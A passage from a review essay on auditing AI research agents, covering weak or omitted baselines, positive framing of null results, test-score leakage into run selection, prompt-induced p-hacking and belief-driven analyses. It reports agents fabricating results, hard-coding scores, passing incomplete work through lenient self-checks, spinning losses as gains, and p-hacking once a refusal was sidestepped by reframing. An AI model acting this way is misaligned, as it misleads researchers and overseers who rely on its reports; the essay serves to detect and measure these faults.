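The reviewers' other complaint about baselines was that the papers didn't compare the new method with anything else. Miyai and colleagues agreed that beating the starting method isn't enough, but thought autonomous systems couldn't yet choose suitable competing methods and reproduce them accurately, so people would have to do it.

The journal version of *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2026) reprints part of an AI-generated paper that shows how an auditor might look for missing baselines. The generated paper's abstract reports a score of 93.0%, against 90.9% for LoCoOp, the method the researchers had supplied, and names no other baseline. Its related-work section cites at least nine other methods for detecting unfamiliar images. The agent sets them aside on the grounds that they typically need much more training data. An expert could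 quickly check whether that is true of all nine.

Trehan and Chopra's one successful paper, which Agents4Science accepted, drew a similar criticism. It tested whether inconsistency among a model's answers can reveal an attempt to bypass the model's safety training, and found that this method fails. The human reviewer noted that the paper mostly used simple baselines and lacked stronger methods. One AI reviewer praised the baselines as appropriate but, in the same review, regretted that a whole class of competing detectors was missing, which suggests that reviewers' remarks are a coarse measure of baseline quality.

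The omission also matters less in that paper than it would elsewhere. Leaving out strong rivals makes a successful method look better than it is, but it doesn't help a paper argue that a method fails. An audit should therefore note what each paper claims before counting a missing rival as a sign of bias.

None of these evaluations reports how many settings an agent tried for each method, so none measures under-tuning directly. They also don't give a rate of weak baselines to compare with the human one, such as the 79% that McGreivy and Hakim found among claimed wins in fluid mechanics. The samples are tiny, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. The evaluations do show that agents have left out baselines, broken them, and searched on only one side of a comparison.

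### Whether agents can build strong baselines

If agents couldn't build good baselines, that alone could explain weak ones, without any inherited habit. Ellington and colleagues provide the best evidence that a current model can build good baselines, at least simple ones. They measure a baseline's strength as the share of the published method's advantage over a trivial rule that the baseline recovers. A baseline can look very different on this measure than on raw scores.

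One of their tasks is to predict how a chemical changes gene activity in a cell. The trivial rule already reaches a correlation of 0.862 with the true values, and the published neural network reaches 0.973. A baseline that reached 0.950 would have a strength of (0.950 − 0.862) / (0.973 − 0.862), or about 0.79, because strength counts only improvement over the trivial rule. Comparing the raw correlations would make the baseline and the network look nearly tied, since 0.950 is 98% of the network's score.

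Claude Opus 5 made five separate attempts at each of the 36 tasks, and the median attempt counted as the result for that task. The median strength across tasks was 95.5%. The mean was lower, at 85.7%, because the model did badly on a few tasks, scoring below 50% on six.

These figures exclude 23 of the 180 attempts, in which the script crashed before producing any predictions. Counting those attempts as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and leaves the median unchanged. The failures still matter for individual tasks, since on one task only one of five attempts produced a score. The rules were also harsh, because the model had one script and one run, with no chance to fix a bug.

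A more serious objection is that the model often knew what score to aim for. The task documentation gave the published score for at least 23 of the 36 tasks. With only one run, the model couldn't keep revising until it reached the target, but it might have used the score to decide how elaborate a baseline to write. In a separate experiment on nine tasks, four of them from the main set, Ellington and colleagues withheld the documentation and masked the scores they found in the paper's text. The median strength was 88% when the model had the full paper and 82% when it had only the data and a bare technical description. The model could evidently build fairly strong baselines without a visible target.

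Losing the documentation did reduce the strength from 101% to 15% on one task, predicting finger forces from nerve signals in muscle. This happened because the documentation included an instruction to fit a separate model for each person and direction of movement. An agent working on its own problem has to discover such things itself.

Another limit is that the prompt asked for a "reasonable" baseline, not a simple one. More than half of the scripts that produced a score used gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and 47 of the 157 used a neural-network library. Ellington and colleagues also compared each baseline with the published score instead of re-running the published method under the same conditions. On one task, the published score was the best of 488 settings, so the published method had been tuned far more than the baseline. Some of the papers or datasets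 may also have been in the model's pretraining data.

Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle on tasks like these. On the nine tasks that Ellington and colleagues used to test the effect of compute, a single attempt limited to 30 minutes, without a graphics processor, produced respectable baselines, with a mean strength of 88%. Five-hour runs with repeated revision reached 96%, but the difference isn't statistically significant with so few tasks. The five-hour runs also had access to the published scores in most cases, and the 30-minute runs did not, so the difference may not be due to compute alone.

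All 36 tasks are supervised prediction problems, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Many machine-learning papers propose methods that are much harder to compare with a baseline, such as a way of training an agent like Dreamer. The obvious baseline for such a method is itself a complicated system, and the results of Ellington and colleagues don't show that a current model could reproduce it.

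### Why ability doesn't settle the question

When someone asks a model for a baseline, the request already specifies that there should be one, and the model can spend all its time on it. The model also has an incentive to make the baseline strong, because that is the whole task, whereas a stronger baseline makes the reported gain smaller when the request is for a new method.

To see how much the request matters, an auditor can give the same model the same problem in both forms. Ask one copy to build a reasonable baseline. Ask another to propose a new method, compare it with whatever it considers appropriate and write up the results. Then measure the strength of the best baseline in that write-up, and subtract:

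shortfall = strength when asked for a baseline − strength of the baseline in the agent's own paper

If the first number is 0.95 and the second is 0.70, inability can't explain the 0.25 shortfall. If both numbers are low, the model probably lacks the skill. If both are high, it doesn't have the habit on that problem. A paper with no baseline should be counted separately, because assigning it a strength of zero would mix up omission with poor tuning.

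A shortfall could still arise because the second copy had to divide its compute between two methods. Giving the agent a separate compute allowance that it can use only on baselines would test this. If the shortfall disappears, the agent had been saving its compute for the new method. If it remains, the prompt, the reward or the training text becomes a more plausible cause.

The first half of this test is useful by itself. An auditor with an agent's finished paper can give the data to a fresh model, tell it nothing about the proposed method, and ask for a baseline. If that baseline scores close to the new method, the paper left out a competitive baseline that would have taken half an hour to build. Ellington and colleagues suggest this kind of check for human papers, and it should work equally well for papers by agents. The check shows that a particular comparison was weak, but only the second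 request can show what the agent does when nobody asks for a baseline.

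## Checking whether an agent reports null results as gains

An agent can test its baseline fairly, find that the new method is no better, and still write the result up as an improvement. To catch this, an auditor has to compare the paper with the runs behind it, because the text alone can look convincing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 117 agent-written papers in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* An automated reviewer that saw only the text rated the best agent's papers about level with the average human submission to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference (5.45 against 5.42 out of 10). Reviewing agents that could also inspect the code and logs scored each agent's papers 0.4 to 0.9 points lower on average. Some of that drop may come from the change of reviewer.

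### Comparing each claim with the log

A reviewer can start by listing every claim of improvement in the title, abstract and conclusion, then finding the logged numbers behind each claim and confirming that they belong to the right method, dataset and metric. The next check is which direction is better, since higher is better for accuracy but worse for error. The reviewer can then compare the difference with the variation between repeated runs, because a 0.2-point gain from a single run means little if a new seed moves the score by half a point. The last step is to search the log for runs that the agent left out of the paper.

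The invented agent with the image classifier could go wrong here in several ways:

| Claim in the paper | What the log contains | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on blurred images "improves" from 88.2% to 87.8% | The same two numbers | Positive framing, or a slip about direction |
| "Competitive" accuracy on small images | The new method scores 3 points lower | Positive framing |
| "Consistent gains across datasets" | Gains on two datasets, and losses on five that the paper omits | Positive framing by omission |
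| A 1.2-point gain on medical images | No run on medical images | Fabrication |
| A 1.2-point gain on street scenes | A 1.2-point gain, but on aerial photographs | Honest error |

*Fabrication* means reporting numbers or work that the agent's records don't contain. Positive framing doesn't require false numbers, so a program that checks every figure in a paper against the log will catch fabrication but miss most positive framing. Honest errors can look like fabrication or positive framing. The mistake about street scenes, for instance, is the kind that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found most often.

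A log seldom reveals why an agent made a mistake, but careless mistakes should go in both directions. An auditor can therefore take all the comparisons that the agent describes and calculate

bias = share of null and negative results described as gains − share of real gains described as null or negative.

Suppose the agent describes 40 comparisons, of which 25 are real gains and 15 are null or negative. It describes 6 of the 15 as gains (40%) and 1 of the 25 as a null result (4%), so the bias is 36 percentage points. If the seven mistakes were spread at random over the 40 comparisons, six or more would be among the 15 null or negative results less than 1% of the time. Bias in omissions can be measured the same way, by subtracting the share of gains the agent left out from the share of null or negative results it left out. One reversed result isn't enough to show either kind of bias.

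### A worse score described as an improvement

An early example comes from the AI Scientist, the Sakana AI system that Beel and colleagues later tested. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) examines in detail one paper the system wrote. Running on Claude Sonnet 3.5, the system was trying to improve a small diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step. The data were points on a plane that formed shapes such as a dinosaur or a pair of crescent moons. The system split the model's network into two branches, one meant for the overall shape and the other for fine detail.

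It measured success by KL divergence, which is lower when the generated points are distributed more like the real ones. On the dinosaur, the divergence fell from 0.989 to 0.862, and the agent correctly reported a 12.8% reduction. On the moons, it rose from 0.090 to 0.093, and the agent reported a "3.3% improvement".

Lu and colleagues confirmed that the numbers in the paper's main results table matched the logs, so the agent hadn't invented them. The size of the change is also correct, since 0.003 is 3.3% of 0.090. The only error is calling the change an "improvement", since lower was better. Lu and colleagues describe this as positive spin and write that the paper tends to present its negative results this way. It could also be an honest mistake, because the agent may have calculated a positive percentage change and forgotten which direction was better.

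In the same paper, the agent fabricated a hardware detail. It wrote that it had used V100 graphics processors, although it had no way of knowing the hardware, which was in fact the newer H100. Although some of its wording was misleading, the agent reported every experiment it ran, including intermediate ones that human authors would usually omit, and admitted that its method needed more computation. The system's automated reviewer recommended rejection but didn't list the reversed result among the paper's weaknesses.

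Lu and colleagues chose this paper themselves. They call it a representative sample of the system's work, and *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), which presents the case again, does too. But one paper can't show how often the system behaves this way. Other systems have shown similar behavior. Trehan and Chopra use "overexcitement" for agents that declare success despite obvious failures. Fujimura's wetland study is a clearer case of positive framing than the moons case, because the agent there broke its own written rule.

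### What the larger audits counted

Larger audits have produced alarming figures, but most of the faults they count are not positive framing. *MLR-Bench* (2025) evaluated six language models and a coding agent on research tasks drawn from a set of 201, which came from workshops at three leading machine-learning conferences. It found that coding agents often produced fabricated or invalidated experimental results (e.g. in 80% of cases). This figure combines both faults and doesn't separately count real results that the agent described too favorably, so it can't be used as a rate of positive framing.

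Zhang and colleagues studied 117 papers by three coding agents: Codex with GPT-5.4, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and Kimi Code with K2.5. Each agent made three attempts at each of 13 computer-science topics, each time choosing its own idea and producing a finished paper. Two of the researchers then checked each paper against the agent's code and results. They found a mismatch in 2 of Codex's 39 papers (5%), 12 of Claude Code's 39 (31%) and 30 of Kimi Code's 39 (77%).

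A mismatch in this audit means the reported numbers differ from the recorded ones, or the agent described components or settings its code didn't use. The audit has no category for positive framing, so a paper could still pass if the agent reported a loss accurately in the results table but called it a gain in the abstract.

The case studies illustrate some of the failures behind the percentages. Kimi Code fabricated results for one paper by writing benchmark scores directly into the code and adding random variation around them. Claude Code claimed to have tested 87 benchmark programs in a paper on compilers, but its files supported only 20. The closest example of positive framing is a Claude Code paper on algorithms for discovering causes, in which the agent sometimes highlighted its own method even when that method was neither best nor second-best. This is the only example among the six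 case studies, and a partial one, but Zhang and colleagues chose the six to illustrate different failures.

The study also compared each agent's plan with what the agent did. In 24% of the papers, the experiments departed from the plan or the manuscript, for example by omitting a planned baseline or ablation. A missing run might have produced an unwelcome result, or the agent might have run out of time, and the 24% figure does not separate these cases. All three agents tended to choose older baselines even when their related-work sections cited newer ones. Their instructions told them to include a strong or recent baseline and never to use an intentionally weak one.

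In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) come closest to counting how often agents frame results positively. They asked scientists, most of them at United States national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and to set the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups. None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check.

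The check was strict, because one failed item was enough to fail a submission. Allowing each submission to fail up to a tenth of the items would still have left 104 failures. The judge was an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, which graded each submission four times. It was also one of the nine contestants and passed the integrity check more often than any other, so its verdicts on itself deserve some caution. Adding up the counts for the nine agents gives these totals, with some submissions appearing in several rows:

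| Integrity fault | Submissions out of 135 |
|---|---|
| Paper and code don't match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 |
| False claims of completed work | 68 |
| Held-out data used during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 |

Positive framing falls mainly under misleading comparisons or conclusions, a category that affected 16% of all submissions and 18% of those that failed. The true share of positively framed papers could be lower, because this category may also include misleading comparisons unrelated to null results. It could also be higher, because the judge might have put losses described as gains in the category for numbers that contradict the evidence. Either way, 114 is far too high a count of positively framed papers.

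None of the 21 submissions came from Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra. They all came from the other six agents and made up 23% of those agents' submissions. A judge that favored itself wouldn't explain why Claude Opus 5.5, from a rival company, had none. Positive framing, at least in forms this judge can detect, does not seem to be a fixed property of language models.

Lee and colleagues report that 83 submissions missed the scientific targets that the scientists had set, so the agent had many disappointing results it could have disguised. Even if those 83 include all 21 misleading submissions, the judge found no misleading comparison or conclusion in the other 62. Some of those 62 may have had other faults, such as invented work.

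False claims of completed work can also start as an honest mistake. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included them at only one. It then built its completion checker from the launcher's list, not the original plan. The checker reported that all 41 scheduled runs were complete, although four planned runs never took place. Lee and colleagues found lenient self-checking of this general kind in 58 of the 64 run records they inspected by hand. An agent that checks itself leniently will pass on false gains even if it has no preference for them, although it should also pass on some false losses.

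### Agents that gave up their positive claims

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* provides the best evidence against a general habit of positive framing. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days to work on the research questions from two unpublished papers. Both agents began with claims that would have been easy to promote and ended with negative ones.

In one study, the agent investigated whether researchers can control a language model's personality by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training, instead of intervening in its internal calculations as it runs. It planned to report that traits instilled through the weights also carry over to behaviors it hadn't trained, but dropped this claim after an early test gave a null result. Its own reviewing agent then gave a draft 3 out of 10 and demanded stronger experiments. A later test gave a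 rival steering method the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. The agent reported this instead of going back to the easier comparison. It used its remaining time to try one more method and recorded that this failed too.

The other question was how to detect when a model for spreadsheet-like data is becoming less accurate on new cases. The agent tried six approaches that used the model's internal workings, rejected all of them within 14 hours and decided to write a negative paper. Later, a repeat on a second model seemed to reverse the negative conclusion, until the agent checked the statistics and found an error. The check was good practice, but the agent had already committed to the negative conclusion, so the episode doesn't show that it would examine a result that supported its conclusion as closely.

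Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm study with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a different scaffold. That agent registered its hypotheses and also reported a negative finding.

These outcomes surprised the researchers. Before the main runs, they had surveyed twelve coauthors about what the agents would do. Of the eleven who answered the relevant question, seven expected the agents to cherry-pick results or p-hack (try different analyses until one looks significant), and four expected them to misreport an experiment or lie about its success. The review of the logs and code found neither kind of behavior in the final papers.

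It did find five cases in which a helper agent invented or misrepresented a result. The lead agent, which had instructions to double-check its helpers' work, caught all five before they reached the papers. An auditor who read only the final drafts would therefore have missed evidence that the model could produce false results.

Alongside its negative main result, the alarm paper made one positive claim, which relied on a questionable baseline. The agent reported that its own simple alarm beat two published methods on artificial data. It used its own version of one of those methods although the original code was public, and the expert reviewer asked for a comparison with the original. On real data, the new alarm's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the agent didn't test the two published methods there. An agent can therefore report its main failure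 honestly and still overstate a smaller success.

### Null results that come too early

The experts who had posed the questions rejected both papers, mainly because the negative findings were weak. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the alarm paper, objected that the agent had tested a few internal signals, found that they failed, and concluded that no internal signal could work. He called this "proof by example". He also wrote that the signals it tested do fail in his own experience, so the narrower finding was probably right.

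David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute found different problems in the personality paper. The agent had picked its five traits by hand and trained the model on small datasets with little justification. It never produced the harmful behaviors it was meant to study, and Africa attributed this largely to the data. The null result may therefore show only that the experiment was too weak to produce the effect.

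An experiment is *underpowered* if it has too little data to detect an effect of the expected size. Suppose a new method really is 1 point better than the baseline, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. With three seeds per method, a standard significance test will detect the improvement only about 23% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 16 seeds per method.

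A null result from the three-seed test is very weak evidence that an idea doesn't work. If 40% of an agent's ideas add 1 point and the rest add nothing, an idea that fails this test still has a 34% chance of being a good one, compared with 12% for an idea that fails the 16-seed test. An agent that abandons ideas after the three-seed test will discard many good ones and may then report that nothing worked, even though every number in its report is correct.

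The order in which agents test their ideas makes this worse. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents started with their most ambitious hypothesis, rejected it on little evidence, did the same with the next, and ended up with their least interesting one. But haste didn't always lead to a null result. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, because its first method had shown some basic positive results and it ignored the other two methods. This looks more like a tendency to commit early than a preference for negative findings.

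Other agents have stopped early too. Lee and colleagues found that in 34 of the 64 runs they inspected, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but documented the shortfall or accepted a poorer solution instead of fixing it. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol noticed that its method beat the baseline on one split of the data but did worse when fitted to the full dataset and on all three new materials. After substantial attempts to improve the method, it wrote a paper about these results. The reporting was honest, and stopping there might be reasonable in ordinary research, but the scientist who set the task had asked for a method that worked.

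An audit that counts only false gains will reward this behavior. Codex had by far the fewest mismatches in the study by Zhang and colleagues, who attribute this partly to its much narrower experiments. They judged 41% of its papers underpowered, and Codex described many of those as pilot or feasibility studies. Claude Code had six times as many mismatches but fewer underpowered papers (26%). Kimi Code had the most mismatches and the highest share of underpowered papers. Moving Codex's experiments to eight faster processors didn't help, and its average review score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The automated reviewers also gave credit for honesty about negative results, which Zhang and colleagues think human reviewers would not count as a strength.

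Null results therefore need their own audit. If the tuning record shows that the agent tried twenty settings for the baseline and one for the new method, the new method may have failed because the agent tuned it too little. The auditor should also estimate the smallest improvement that the experiment could have detected. It helps to have the agent run the same experiment on a method already known to work, as a positive control. If the known improvement doesn't appear either, the null result provides little evidence about the new idea. Finally, the conclusion should cover only the methods and data that the agent tested.

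### Why early null results count against simple copying

The two main runs by Kirgis and colleagues and the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol all produced papers reporting mainly negative results. A model that copied the published literature would hardly ever conclude that its own idea had failed, since about 95% of the abstracts McGreivy and Hakim counted mentioned only positive results.

If an agent announced success 95% of the time whatever its experiments showed, the chance of three negative papers in a row would be about 1 in 8,000. That figure overstates the evidence, because two of the runs tackled the same question and all three had similar instructions. Counting each question once gives 1 in 400, so these results would still be unlikely from an agent that copied the literature's success rate.

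The papers collected by Zhang and colleagues suggest the same thing. Nine of the 117 titles (8%) explicitly report a negative result or a negative study. Codex wrote five of these papers, Claude Code three and Kimi Code one. The count excludes any papers that report failure only in the text. The fairer human comparison is again with registered reports, in which null results are far more common.

Published papers leave out most abandoned ideas, so models are also unlikely to learn from them to give up early. An agent that drops an idea after one quick test more likely lacks persistence or judgment than imitates the literature.

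But the negative papers could have other explanations. Zhang and colleagues told agents to report negative results honestly, but also described a paper as a story that includes "evidence it works". Kirgis and colleagues required a paper and gave the agents no option to abstain, which they acknowledge may have led one agent to write up a negative result. The agents could also be imitating papers subtitled "a negative result", which models have read. Or a model might lean toward gains after pretraining and lose that tendency in post-training. The negative papers are evidence against the idea that agents reproduce the literature's success rate in whatever they write, but they don't show whether the same models would favor gains if a prompt asked for an improvement.

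## Ruling out the prompt and the selection of runs as the cause

The agents that gave up their positive claims had particular instructions. The same models might have written very different papers with other instructions or another rule for choosing which run to write up. Researchers should therefore check the scaffold before attributing a model's bias to its training. The scaffold is also the easiest part to change, because changing it requires no retraining.

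Selection can produce a strong bias on its own. Suppose a new method is worthless, but each run has a 5% chance of looking like a real gain. If a scaffold makes *n* independent runs and passes only the best one to a perfectly honest model, the chance that the paper reports a false gain is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

This is 64% for 20 runs and 95% for 59 runs. The second figure is about the same as the share of abstracts in which McGreivy and Hakim found only positive results. With 59 runs, the agent's papers would therefore report positive results about as often as the literature does, even if its model had not been trained on any of it.

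A prompt that asks for a publishable improvement can have a similar effect. To check for both causes, an auditor can run the same model on the same tasks with a neutral request, and have it write up either every run or one picked at random. In the notation used earlier, T and P stay fixed while S changes. If the fault disappears, the scaffold was necessary for it, and a resemblance to published papers is no longer a reason to attribute it to training. Training could still explain why the prompt produced the fault in this model when it would not have in another. If the fault remains, either the model itself causes it or the model lacks the skill or compute to do better.

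### How test scores reached the selection step

Machine-learning researchers normally split their data into three parts. They train a model on the training data, choose between versions of it using the validation data, and measure the chosen version once on the test data. If they instead choose the version with the best test score, that score is no longer a reliable measurement, because part of it is probably luck.

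Luo and colleagues tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 for this mistake using an invented task, in which a program must work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of colored shapes. Because the task was new, neither system could have memorised results for it.

Both systems have a step that picks the most promising experiment. Agent Laboratory scores each finished run between 0 and 1, using the plan, the code and the results, and then tries to improve the highest-scoring one. The AI Scientist v2 explores many branches of an experiment, compares several candidates at once, and chooses one to develop further or report. In both systems, the results available at this step could include test scores.

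To find out whether test scores affected the choice, Luo and colleagues took 20 research projects from each system. From each project's log they picked five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then made a second version of each set, reversing only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. Each system chose from each version ten times, which gives 200 choices per condition. If a system ignored test scores, its choices should have stayed about the same.

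| Candidate's rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

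Agent Laboratory still chose the candidate with the best training and validation results more often than any other, so test scores influenced its choice but did not fully determine it. The effect on The AI Scientist v2 was much larger. It never chose the bottom candidate with the original scores, but chose it about half the time once that candidate had the best test score. Only the test scores differed, so they must have caused the shift.

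The experiment doesn't show how much this selection inflated the scores in finished papers. Luo and colleagues used 10,000 test examples, so luck would inflate the scores only slightly. If five candidates all had a true accuracy of 80%, picking the best test score would add about half a percentage point on average. With only 500 test examples, it would add about two points, which could be mistaken for a modest improvement. Both figures are probably a little high, because candidates tested on the same examples tend to make some of the same mistakes.

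If a scaffold asks a language model to choose which run to keep, a preference for high test scores could come from that model. Hiding the test scores until the choice is final would remove the bias whether or not it came from the model. To find the source, an auditor could replace the model's judgment with a fixed rule, such as "keep the run with the highest validation score", and see what changes.

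A reader of the finished paper is unlikely to notice this kind of selection. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect it in a set of projects, half of which contained it. The model was right 53.5% of the time, barely better than guessing, when it had only the paper, and 70% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

### A choice of metrics and datasets

Selecting runs by test score could be part of a wider tendency to pick whatever looks good. Luo and colleagues tested this by offering two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to sequences with many different colors. They mislabelled part of the test data so that one measure would give a lower score than the other (by about three to five points for a simple baseline). A system with this tendency could report only the higher score.

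Neither system consistently reported only the more flattering measure. When the prompt listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, although it was the less flattering one in half of them. When the prompt listed the color measure first, Agent Laboratory reported both measures in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only the shape measure, which was the more flattering one each time, but three cases could easily be chance. The AI Scientist v2 reported just one of the two measures in 2 of 40 runs, and both times it was the less flattering one. It often replaced both with a measure of its own.

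Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse, though with ten runs per condition they could have missed a weak preference. But the order of two items in a prompt clearly had a large effect on what Agent Laboratory reported, and someone who saw only its papers could have mistaken that effect for a deliberate choice.

The prompt also affected which datasets The AI Scientist v2 chose. Luo and colleagues offered it 20 datasets of varying difficulty under meaningless names. When the prompt gave no previous scores, it chose from the easiest of five difficulty groups 18% of the time. When the prompt included the best previous score on each dataset, that share rose to 47%. The system favored easy datasets only when the prompt supplied the scores, though it may have learned from papers to prefer high numbers.

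### Prompts that changed the conclusion

*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarizes an experiment on p-hacking that Asher and colleagues reported in February 2026. Two coding agents reanalyzed data from four political science studies that had found little or no effect. Asher and colleagues varied how they described the research in the prompt and how hard they pushed for a significant result.

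The agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts. When asked directly for significant results, the agents refused and called the request scientific misconduct. But when a prompt presented searching for significant results as legitimate statistical practice, they tried many specifications (combinations of variables, data and statistical model) and reported inflated estimates. The inflation was larger where the study's design left the analyst more freedom.

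The same models therefore p-hacked in response to some requests but not others. If training had taught them to p-hack in every setting, they should have done so under the ordinary prompts too. Training may explain why they refused the direct requests, and perhaps also why the refusal was so easy to get around.

A later experiment by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, separated the analysis from the conclusion. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human teams had already analyzed for the same question. Each agent did this 20 times, with no memory of earlier runs. With a neutral prompt, Claude Code fitted about 53 specifications per run and Codex about 18. Most estimates from both agents, like most from the human teams, were too close to zero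 to be statistically significant.

Alizadeh and colleagues also prompted the agents to look for findings in favor of the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. The other agent did not reverse its verdicts in this way, so the effect does not hold for all coding agents.

The reversal depended on how the agent turned its estimates into a verdict. An analyst might set a rule for this, such as calling the hypothesis supported if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant. Alizadeh and colleagues found that the prompt worked by getting Claude Code to omit such a rule, rather than to adopt a more lenient one. Without a rule, the agent had many results to choose from. Under the neutral prompt, about 19% of its estimates, or about ten in a typical run, were negative and significant.

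The machine-learning equivalent would be the hypothetical agent's claim of "consistent gains" after gains on two datasets and losses on five. If the agent had committed beforehand to claim success only if it saw gains on at least five datasets, it would have had to report a failure.

A scaffold could enforce such a commitment by fixing the rule before the runs start and applying it automatically. Claude Code's estimates were nearly the same under both prompts, so a fixed rule should have given nearly the same verdicts. The split also means positive framing and weak baselines need separate tests, since a prompt can affect one without affecting the other.

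Accuracy scores can even improve under a biased prompt. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), agents tried to reproduce published results. When a prompt encouraged them to settle on the analysis closest to the original, Claude Code's accuracy rose only from 93.4% to 94.1% of tasks, but Codex's rose from 62.1% to 74.1%. Codex's higher score is weak evidence that the prompt was harmless, because an agent that searches for a known answer is more likely to arrive at it even if it doesn't analyze the data any better.

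### A prompt can also make null results too strong

In their own experiment, Balani and Panda gave a model a fixed summary of a study's results, so it did no analysis itself, and asked what the results showed. They asked neutrally, with an emphasis on honesty, with pressure toward a favorable reading, or with pressure toward a hostile one. The summaries described a genuine effect, an apparent effect with another explanation, a well-supported null result, or a null result from a study that was too small. They collected 30 responses for each combination of request and summary, and a language model judged each response against the correct interpretation.

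With the neutral request, the model reached a wrong conclusion in only 1 of 120 responses. If it had learned from papers to present everything as a success, it should have done so here. But the task was much easier than writing a paper, because the summary included the important numbers and the model was not reporting on a method of its own.

Pressing for a favorable reading rarely made the model overstate a result. Across all 480 responses, the judge flagged only five for making a result look better than it was. For the study that was too small, all 30 responses to the favorable request reached a wrong conclusion, mostly by presenting the result as good evidence of no effect when the study could not show whether there was one. The hostile request made the model doubt a real effect in 29 of 30 responses. A prompt can therefore produce unjustified negative conclusions as well as positive ones.

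### Prompts that changed the analysis as well

Prompts sometimes change the estimates, but not always. Alizadeh and colleagues found that a prompt giving the agents an anti-immigration outlook changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. On the same question, *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) found that a stated belief did change the estimates.

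Twenty agents received a short paragraph expressing a pro-immigration view, and another 20 received one expressing the opposite view. All the agents ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, worked on the same data and were told to analyze it rigorously. None was asked for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, looking at the earlier results before deciding what to try next. It then picked one of the 100 models for its report.

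The two groups' reported estimates differed by 0.020 on average, in the direction of their assigned beliefs. Human researchers with opposing views had differed by 0.028 on the same question. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any link between immigration and attitudes, the two groups' estimates still differed by 0.008, and that difference had to come from the agents' choices in the analysis.

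According to the logs, the two groups got nearly identical results in the first round, and the gap between them grew as the agents reacted to what they had found. For example, a pro-immigration agent treated a negative estimate as probably misleading and planned a different analysis, while an anti-immigration agent treated nearly the same estimate as a finding. The gap widened again when the agents each chose one final model. Agents given opposing beliefs on three other questions, about coffee, social media and gut bacteria, behaved similarly.

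The scaffold may be one reason beliefs changed the estimates in this study but not in the one by Alizadeh and colleagues. Miao and colleagues required ten rounds of searching and a single final answer, which gave the agents many opportunities to favor one side. Alizadeh and colleagues compared all the estimates their agents produced, so no single choice could have much influence. The models also differed, but this seems a less likely explanation because Miao and colleagues found similar gaps when they switched to Codex with GPT-5.4.

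These differences would be hard to find by reviewing each report separately, because the opposing conclusions came mostly from defensible analyses. Of the 160 reports on the four questions, 137 (86%) passed an AI review for major errors in method. A reader would have to know about the other 99 models to see the problem.

*Inference after coding agents* (2026) shows an extreme case of such selection. On 99 simulated datasets, agents with an open-ended task reported a significant result 97 times, although a single valid test would give a false positive only about 5% of the time. In repeated runs, the agents almost never went back to the original analysis if it wasn't significant. The study estimates the strength of this preference by rerunning the agent many times, then corrects for it, which lowers the false-positive rate to 5.1%.

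Because this correction works without changing the model, it is useful even to someone who doesn't know where the preference came from, but it also doesn't identify the source. A rate of 98% is specific to one combination of model, prompt and task, and a prompt that asks for an effect could produce that rate in a model with no preference of its own.

### The society of 936 agents

Agents that work together can also respond to what their community rewards. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories wrote 936 studies, posted them on a shared server and reviewed one another's work. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, and most of the experiments trained or examined small language models.

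Negative results earned the same credit as positive ones in this community, and agents cited them just as often. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, far below McGreivy and Hakim's 95%, although the two figures measure different things.

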